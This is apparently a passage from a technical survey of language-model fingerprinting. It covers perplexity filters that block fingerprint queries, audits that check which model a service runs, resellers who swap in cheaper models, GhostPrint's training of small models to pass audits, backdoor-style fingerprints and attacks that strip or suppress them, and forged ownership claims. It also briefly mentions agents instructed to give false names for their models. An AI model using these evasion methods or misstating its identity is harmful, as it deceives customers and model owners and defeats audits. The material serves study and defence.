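A copier who runs the suspect model sees every query that comes in, and optimized prompts do not look like anything a customer would write. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, used this to block them. Their filter gives each incoming prompt to a small language model and computes the log-perplexity:

−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

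Each term is the log of the probability the small model assigned to token xᵢ, given the tokens before it. The average is low for ordinary sentences and high for gibberish. The copier measures the average on real conversations, sets a threshold above the normal range, and refuses any prompt whose average exceeds it.

Nasery and colleagues tried the filter on 128 ProFLingo prompts and 128 from RoFL, a 2025 method that starts from random tokens and optimizes them to get the same reply from the source model and several models derived from it. With the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B as the small model, the attack success rate was about 100% against both methods. The filter rarely refused a benchmark question, so the copier's model kept almost all of its accuracy on four standard benchmarks. Even with GPT-2, a model from 2019, the filter blocked most of the prompts. The filter doesn't change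 the suspect's weights, so ProFLingo's resistance to fine-tuning doesn't protect against it.

LLMPrint partly withstands perplexity filtering. In a test with Llama-3-8B as the source model, 80.7% of its prompts passed a perplexity detector, and those prompts alone identified 92% of the further-trained models from text, with no false positives. But Hu and colleagues used a different detector from the one Nasery and colleagues built, and a copier willing to refuse more customers could set a stricter threshold. A copier who obtains the prompts and token pairs can also fine-tune the model to remove its preferences between those tokens. Gubri and colleagues suggested adding a perplexity penalty to TRAP's optimization, which should make the suffixes look more natural, but they didn't test it. Nasery and colleagues recommend queries that nobody can distinguish from a normal user's.

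### Checking which model a service runs

A customer who suspects that a service has substituted a cheaper model can compare its answers with those of known models. LLMmap, which Dario Pasquini and two colleagues introduced in 2024, sends eight fixed probes and passes the answers to a trained classifier. According to *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), the classifier identifies the specific version of the model. It turns the answers into a list of numbers and finds the closest match in a database of known models. If the service's model is not in the database, the closest match will be wrong.

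Ordinary text can be enough to recognise a model. Pasquini and colleagues cite a classifier by Sun and colleagues that distinguished models from five vendors with 97% accuracy, using only their replies. In their own experiments, Pasquini and colleagues instructed AI agents attacking a decoy computer system to give false names for their underlying models. This made the names useless as evidence, but the agents' writing still helped to identify the models.

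Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, avoid naming the substitute. Their test only asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model with the same settings. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then computes the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (average similarity within the trusted answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

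The similarity of two answers is the share of positions at which they have the same character. Suppose the trusted copy answers a prompt with "cat" and "car", and the service answers with "dog" and "dot". Each pair agrees at two of three positions, so the average similarity within each set is 2/3. The only match between the sets is the final "t" of "cat" and "dot", so the average over the four cross-pairs is 1/12. The MMD is 2/3 + 2/3 − 2 × 1/12, or about 1.17.

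To see whether that is unusually large, the tester can shuffle answers between the two sets, much as Zhu and colleagues shuffle hidden units. The other two ways to split these four words in half give −0.83 and −0.33, so the real split is the most extreme. But with only three possible splits, the p-value is 1/3, so a real test needs many more answers.

Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt. At a 5% false positive rate, it detected quantization or a text watermark 77.4% of the time in the median case. It nearly always detected a switch to a different model, except between two Llama models, where it detected the switch about three-quarters of the time.

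In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers one model) for four Llama models from nine companies. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision model and a common 16-bit version. Eleven endpoints failed, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. All the endpoints of the company Perplexity failed, and the answers from its Llama-3-8B were about as far from the original's as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. A failure does not show that a company switched models, because quantization, further training or a fault in the software can also change the answers. (One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this.)

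### Unofficial resellers

That audit covered established providers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini to people who can't afford the official service or live where it is unavailable. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models on each of three services.

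LLMmap matched 11 of these 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a model other than the advertised one. Another three matched the advertised model, but at an unusually large distance. The equality test rejected 40 of 66 comparisons with the official services. To estimate the error rates, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own with known models. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions, while the equality test wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. At a 3% false positive rate, LLMmap would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average, so false positives at that rate cannot explain the 11 mismatches.

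The individual matches are less convincing than the total. LLMmap matched two resellers' "GPT-5" to GLM-4-9B, a nine-billion-parameter open model from 2024. Yet their accuracy on a hard mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 percentage points below that of the official GPT-5, which such a small model could hardly have achieved. The distances to GLM-4-9B were also large, so the resellers may have been running a model that was not in the database. Another endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched the full GPT-5, though a reseller would have little reason to make that substitution. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of substitution, but not proof.

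A reseller's model could also pass the test and still perform poorly. Gemini-2.5-flash matched correctly at all three resellers, but its accuracy there on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% at the official service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but reduced how much reasoning it did before answering.

### Cheap models trained to pass

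A provider who knows how customers test a service can prepare for it. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) built an attack called GhostPrint, in which the provider trains a small model to imitate a larger one's answers to the kinds of prompts a test uses. The small model then writes several answers to each prompt. The provider uses its own version of the test to pick the most convincing answer to each, and trains the small model again on those answers. To reduce the resources needed, the training adjusts only a small set of added weights.

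They argue that such a limited adjustment cannot make a small model imitate a large one on every prompt, but can come close if the test prompts are all similar. LLMmap's probes are very similar to one another. The table shows how often each test accepted the small model as the large one before and after training.

| Small model and the model it imitates | LLMmap | Text classifier | Equality test |
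|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B as 7B | 12% → 95% | 7% → 59% | 7% → 23% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as 7B | 4% → 76% | 7% → 71% | 33% → 40% |
| Phi-3 mini as medium | 6% → 80% | 29% → 64% | 43% → 60% |

The paper reports results for these three tests, although its conclusion mentions four. LLMmap accepted the genuine large models 81% to 92% of the time, so it could barely tell them from the imitations. The equality test did much better, accepting the genuine models at least 96% of the time, and most of the imitations that passed it would have passed without any training. Imitating a model from a different family was much harder. LLMmap accepted a Gemma model imitating Qwen 0% of the time and a Qwen model imitating Gemma 6% of the time, although the text classifier accepted both more than 95% of the time.

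GhostPrint did not make the small models more capable. The Gemma imitation solved 9% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the model it imitated solved 50%. A customer who ran an ordinary benchmark alongside LLMmap would have noticed the difference.

### Conversations that change hands

All these checks use fresh conversations, but a reseller can also switch models partway through a conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studied a reseller that sends the first four turns to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. Later turns cost the most because each new request includes the whole conversation so far, so switching after turn four of eight saved 52% to 61% of the bill.

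A cheaper model that takes over a conversation partway through picks up the style of the text it is continuing, which can make it harder to detect. One classifier detected DeepSeek in place of Claude Sonnet 97% of the time when DeepSeek had written all the replies, but only 72% of the time when it took over from Sonnet. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, detection fell from 87% to 54%. The drop was much smaller when the genuine model was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Training the classifier on switched conversations improved detection of DeepSeek, but not of a substitute missing from the training data.

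To check that style was responsible, Tian had other models rewrite the earlier turns while keeping their content. Rewriting them in a third model's style made the next reply more like that model's. Copying was not the cause, since only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's replies also appeared earlier in the conversation.

Long conversations can also make an honest service look dishonest. When Tian compared nine models' answers late in a conversation with the same models' answers in fresh ones, the equality test rejected every model in at least 55% of trials. Asked for a random digit, Gemma-3-27B chose 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. The test assumes that both sets of answers respond to the same input, which isn't true here because the earlier conversation is part of the input.

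Tian's remedy, Lineup, gives the genuine model the same conversation. At each turn under test, the tester sends the full history to the official service four times and scores all five replies (the reseller's and the four official ones) by how much each resembles the genuine model's writing. If the reseller is honest, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places. The tester turns the place into a number between 0 and 1:

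u = (number of official replies that score lower + V) / 5

*V* is a random number between 0 and 1, which makes every value of *u* equally likely for an honest reseller. Tied scores need a small correction. The tester then adds up −2 log *u* over the *k* turns and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom.

Suppose the reseller's reply comes last in all four turns and V is 0.5 each time. Then *u* is 0.1 for every turn and the total is 18.4. An honest reseller's total would exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time, so the tester rejects the claim. One turn with *u* at 0.1 would not be enough to reject it. With four official replies per turn, a test on a single turn can detect at most a quarter of substitutions at this false positive rate.

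Tian tested Lineup on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with three substitutes for each. Lineup flagged 5.6% of honest conversations and detected 81% of switched ones after four turns. The 16 official replies cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. A classifier with a threshold set on recent honest conversations detected 77%, but customers rarely have such conversations to calibrate on. A variant that replaces the ranking with an MMD statistic, using a neural network to measure similarity, detected every switched conversation.

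The tester must have access to the official service, use the same settings as the reseller, and collect the official replies at about the same time as the reseller's. When Tian collected them two to four days late, Lineup wrongly flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet conversations, perhaps because the official service had changed. A reseller who knows the scoring method can also generate eight replies and send the most convincing one, which reduced detection from 90% to 78% in a trial on open models. Tian also tested resellers that prompted the substitute to imitate the genuine model or rewrote its replies. These methods reduced detection less, but none of the resellers fine-tuned the substitute as GhostPrint does.

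## Fingerprints trained into a model, their removal, and false ownership claims

Before releasing a model, its owner can plant an active fingerprint in it, usually by training it to give a fixed response to a secret question. The technique comes from computer security, where attackers use such a "backdoor" to hide harmful behaviour in a model. Because the response is trained in, the owner can word the question freely, so it can look like an ordinary customer's query and pass a perplexity filter. But the extra training can make the model worse, and a copier can try to remove the response with further training.

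### A secret question with a fixed response

In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a model to answer ten secret questions with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Each question contains a jumble of characters drawn from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens. In the version meant for black-box tests, the question also asks the model to decrypt the jumble and hints that it is a fingerprint message. The model learns to reply that the message is "hedgehog".

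Training on these strings alone could damage the model's normal behaviour, so Xu, Wang and colleagues added five ordinary instructions with normal answers for every secret question. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on the resulting 60 examples took less than a minute on one graphics processor. Nasery, Contente and colleagues describe further examples that prevent accidental triggering. These ask the model to decrypt a different random string, and the correct answer is "I am sorry, this is a random message".

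To test whether fingerprints survive fine-tuning, Xu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each of four fingerprinted models separately on three sets of instructions. Eleven of the 12 resulting models still gave every secret response, and the other gave 75% of them. Ordinary questions never triggered the response, but jumbled inputs similar to the secret ones sometimes did, up to 36% of the time in one model. Another version of the method survived fine-tuning perfectly on all 11 models they tried. It needs white-box access because the owner attaches a small, private piece of network to the suspect model's embeddings.

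*CTCC* (2025), however, reports that none of the fingerprints survived further fine-tuning on Llama 2 and Llama 3. It suggests that LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, may be the reason. Xu, Wang and colleagues had also noticed that fingerprints planted with LoRA are easier to erase, so an owner who wants a lasting fingerprint should probably train all the weights.

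A system prompt can suppress the secret response without any training. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) found that telling a model with instructional fingerprints to answer courteously lowered the probability of the secret response to below 4%. The paper's method, Chain and Hash, includes many system prompts in the training examples so that the model learns to ignore them when given a secret question. Across seven test prompts, including one telling the model to talk like a pirate, the average probability of the secret response was 83% for questions in plain English. It was above 99% for questions made of random tokens, but a filter could catch those questions.

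### Fitting thousands of fingerprints into one model

If the owner pairs natural questions with random responses, the model has to learn answers to which it assigns almost no probability, and this distorts its other answers too. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) found that performance dropped sharply beyond 256 such pairs. The paper proposes perinucleus sampling, which picks a response that is improbable but still makes sense.

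The method ranks the possible first tokens of the answer by probability. The most probable ones, which together reach 80%, form the "nucleus". The owner picks the response at random from the next three tokens. Suppose the question is when to visit Kyoto, and the model gives "spring" a probability of 50%, "autumn" 34%, "summer" 7%, "winter" 5% and "May" 2%. Spring and autumn form the nucleus, so the response will be summer, winter or May. In practice the responses are less probable, averaging 1.4%.

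Nasery, Hayase and colleagues repeatedly pulled the weights back towards their original values during training and mixed in text that the original model had written. With these precautions, they fitted 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B without significantly reducing its performance. When they planted 8,192, more than 60% survived fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions. Survival was 77% with 1,024 fingerprints, compared with 9% for fingerprints that paired natural questions with random responses. Leaving out the precautions raised survival to 97% but lowered the average benchmark score from 61.1 to 58.0.

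A sensible response is also one that an independent model might give, so the owner needs more matches to be sure. If the owner chose each response at random from *k* tokens and kept the choice secret, an independent model has at most a 1/*k* chance of matching it. For *M* fingerprints and a rule that requires more than *m* matches (with *m* above *M*/*k*), the false positive rate is at most:

exp( −(2/M) × (m − M/k)² )

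With *k* at 3, requiring more than six matches out of ten only guarantees a rate below 25%. Requiring more than 60 out of 100, the same proportion, guarantees a rate below one in a million. Spare fingerprints are also useful because other copiers can block a question once the owner has revealed it to prove a claim.

Large numbers of fingerprints also help an owner who licenses a model to several companies and marks each copy differently to trace leaks. Companies that collude can run their copies side by side and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree. If no two copies share a fingerprint, this blocks every fingerprint question. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore put each fingerprint into a random subset of the copies. Some fingerprints end up in all the colluders' copies, so those copies agree and the colluders let the answer through. The owner asks every question and, for each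 fingerprint response, adds a point to every copy that contains that fingerprint. The copy with the most points is the likely source.

The test used 2,048 copies and three colluders, and each fingerprint had a 24.3% chance of being in any given copy. Any three copies then share about 1.4% of the fingerprints (0.243³), or 29 out of 2,048. If only those 29 survive the collusion, each colluder's copy scores 29 points and an innocent company's copy about 7. Detection was nearly perfect with more than 2,048 fingerprints in total, or about 500 per copy. The number required rises steeply with the number of colluders, but so does the computation they need, because they have to run every copy on every query. The method guarantees finding at least one colluder, but not all of them.

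### Removing a fingerprint by training or merging

Ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably remove a fingerprint, because the new data usually has nothing to do with the secret questions. In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) planted three kinds of fingerprint by training all the weights, and further fine-tuning removed none of them. They also tried MEraser, a 2025 attack designed to erase backdoors. It trains the copy on mismatched questions and answers to break the link between the secret question and its response, then on clean data to preserve the model's abilities. Its attack success rate was between 90% and 100%. But each kind of fingerprint required different training settings, and a copier who doesn't know which kind is in the model would find them hard to choose.

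A copier can also dilute the fingerprint by merging the model's weights with those of a similar model that lacks it. This worked erratically in Fu and colleagues' comparison. In one case, merging removed the entire fingerprint at one mixing ratio and none of it at others. MergePrint, a method from 2024, prepares the fingerprint for merging. The owner first optimizes questions whose responses should survive a merger, then trains those responses into the model. However, the optimized questions are gibberish, and Nasery, Contente and colleagues blocked nearly all of them with a perplexity filter.

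### Suppressing the response

A copier can also leave the fingerprint in the weights and stop the response from reaching the owner. Fu and colleagues did this by combining the outputs of three models. At each step, their system generally considers only tokens that at least two of the models rank among the most likely. The secret response is likely only in the model that learned it, so the system excludes it. This blocked every response from Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain and Hash, and a third method that uses more natural answers. The combined system also performed at least as well on benchmarks as the best of its three models. Sharing fingerprints among copies of one model would not prevent this attack, because the other two models are unrelated to it. However, the copier must run three models of similar quality for every query.

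Nasery, Contente and colleagues showed that a copier needs only one model to keep serving useful answers to customers while evading the owner's test. They assume the copier has the fingerprinted model's weights, can alter them, and knows how the fingerprinting method works, but does not know the owner's secret questions or responses. The copier also has no other model of the same quality, so cannot have a better model rewrite every answer.

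Their attack relies on a model being unusually confident when it repeats something it has memorised. When the copier's system detects suspiciously high confidence near the start of an answer, it suppresses the most likely token and others that resemble it. Most normal answers pass through unchanged. With Instructional Fingerprinting, the examples meant to prevent accidental triggering helped the attack. The model's second most likely output was often the opening of "I am sorry, this is a random message", so blocking the first produced a harmless refusal.

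The table shows the attack success rates, and how much accuracy the attack cost on four benchmarks relative to the unattacked model.

| Fingerprint | What counts as a match | Attack success rate | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Secret word anywhere in the answer | 100% | Under 5% |
| Chain and Hash | Response anywhere in the answer | 95% | Under 6% |
| Perinucleus | Response anywhere in the answer | 100% | Under 5% |
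| Domain-specific watermarks | Statistical pattern in the answer | 65% | About 8% |

For Chain and Hash, the rate was 100% under its designers' rule that the answer must begin with the response. These rates are for individual questions, and an owner may need only a few. In the Chain and Hash trial, 5% of 128 fingerprints is about six, which could still support a claim if independent models almost never give those responses. Nasery, Contente and colleagues planted at most 128 fingerprints per model, so the trial does not show how an owner with thousands of perinucleus fingerprints would fare.

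Domain-specific watermarks held up better because they don't depend on a memorised answer. The owner trains the model to favour certain word pairs on one subject, such as health, then checks whether those pairs are unusually common in its answers. The copier can learn some of the pairs because the model also favours them in answers on other subjects. Suppressing them raised the median p-value for a single answer from about 10⁻¹¹ to 0.05, but an owner could still combine evidence from several answers.

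Nasery, Contente and colleagues recommend questions that look like a normal user's and responses that do not stand out in the model's output probabilities. They advise against tests that require the model to repeat a memorised text exactly. They also want fingerprints to be independent of one another and impossible to discover by prompting the model. Making the responses less conspicuous is hard because ordinary fine-tuning more easily removes a fingerprint when the model assigns its response a lower probability.

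### Accusing an innocent model

These attacks all help someone who has copied a model, but a dishonest accuser can also rig the test so that it identifies an independent model as a copy. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, did this to image classifiers with adversarial examples that work on many models.

To make conferrable examples, for instance, an honest owner discards any picture that fools independent models, while a dishonest accuser searches for pictures that fool them too. Classifiers trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses, so the accuser's pictures will probably fool a model the accuser has never seen. A judge who checks only the suspect's answers cannot tell how the accuser chose the pictures.

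Liu and colleagues made false claims harder by requiring the accuser to deposit securely timestamped evidence before the suspect model existed. They set the threshold halfway between the matching rates of independent models and real copies, which was 57.5% for conferrable examples on CIFAR-10. An independent model with a different architecture and different training images matched 94.3% of the rigged examples, compared with 87% for a real copy on honest examples. False claims also succeeded against the five other methods they tested, including dataset inference. Preparing the rigged images took about 14 minutes, excluding the time to train the accuser's own models.

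They also succeeded in falsely claiming ownership of the model behind Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image recognition service. They knew nothing about its design or training data, yet it gave the label they wanted on 68.4% of their rigged pictures, above the 28.5% threshold for conferrable examples. The task had only two labels, so any picture that fooled the service produced the wrong label they wanted. A false claim would be harder with many labels, although it also worked on the ten-class datasets.

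A judge can defend against this by trying the accuser's pictures on several independent models and rejecting the claim if those models "fail" too. An accuser who can query the judge's models repeatedly might find pictures that don't make them "fail", so the judge would have to limit the number of claims. Model makers can also protect themselves with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this cut the false match from 94.3% to 32.5% but also lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. All these experiments used image models, and the accuser had data similar to the suspect's training data.

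Xu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge a simpler way to falsely claim ownership of a language model. An accuser can choose a question that many models answer the same way and present the shared answer as a secret response. The researchers suggest having a trusted third party register fingerprints and reject generic ones.

### Letting a hash choose the responses

Chain and Hash takes the choice of response away from the accuser. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 possible responses, such as "Sure" and "Absolutely". A cryptographic hash function then assigns a response to each question. Such a function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. For question *i*, the calculation is:

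response number = last byte of SHA-256( question i, all ten questions, all 256 responses )

A byte has 256 possible values, one for each response. The owner trains the model to give the assigned responses, and anyone can later repeat the calculation to check them. If an accuser changes even one letter of one question, the assigned responses to all ten change unpredictably. The method used to make false claims on image models therefore doesn't work here, because every adjustment to a question also changes its assigned response.

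Russinovich and colleagues accept an ownership claim if at least two of the ten answers begin with the assigned response. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) rebuilt the method and asked three fingerprinted models each question once. The models gave seven, eight and nine of the ten assigned responses, while models without the fingerprint gave none.

Suppose an independent model answers every question with something from the list. Each answer then has a 1/256 chance of being the assigned one, and the chance of two or more matches is:

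1 − (255/256)¹⁰ − 10 × (1/256) × (255/256)⁹ ≈ 0.00067

That is about one in 1,500. Russinovich and colleagues get a lower figure, about one in 22,000, because they assume that an independent model gives the assigned response only once in 1,000 questions, since most of its answers would not be on the list.

Both figures apply to an accuser who tries a single set of questions. One who tries *n* sets and shows the judge only the best succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00067)ⁿ. That probability reaches 50% after about 1,030 sets and 99.9% after 10,000. At Russinovich and colleagues' lower rate, it takes about 15,500 sets to reach 50%. A claim needs only two matching responses, but they describe forgery as infeasible because the chance of guessing all ten is at most (1/256)¹⁰.

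The accuser doesn't have to query the model again for each set. They can collect questions that the model reliably answers with "Sure" or another response on the list, then keep rewording one spare question. Each rewording changes the responses assigned to all the other questions, and a computer can check thousands of versions for matches in well under a second. Russinovich and colleagues settle competing claims by asking who can show a fingerprint on the earliest public version of the model, which assumes that nobody can forge one without training. Matches found by searching need no training, so an accuser could find them on the earliest version too.

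A timestamp would prevent this search if the owner had to deposit the questions and responses before the suspect model appeared. The register would also have to show how many sets each person deposited, since an accuser could deposit thousands and reveal only the one that worked. The chance of a false match rises from 0.07% with one set to about 6.5% with 100.

A stricter threshold of eight matches out of ten would also help, lowering the chance of a false match for one set to about two in a billion billion. But it would miss some real copiers. When Russinovich and colleagues had another language model paraphrase a fingerprinted model's answers, only two of the ten responses survived.
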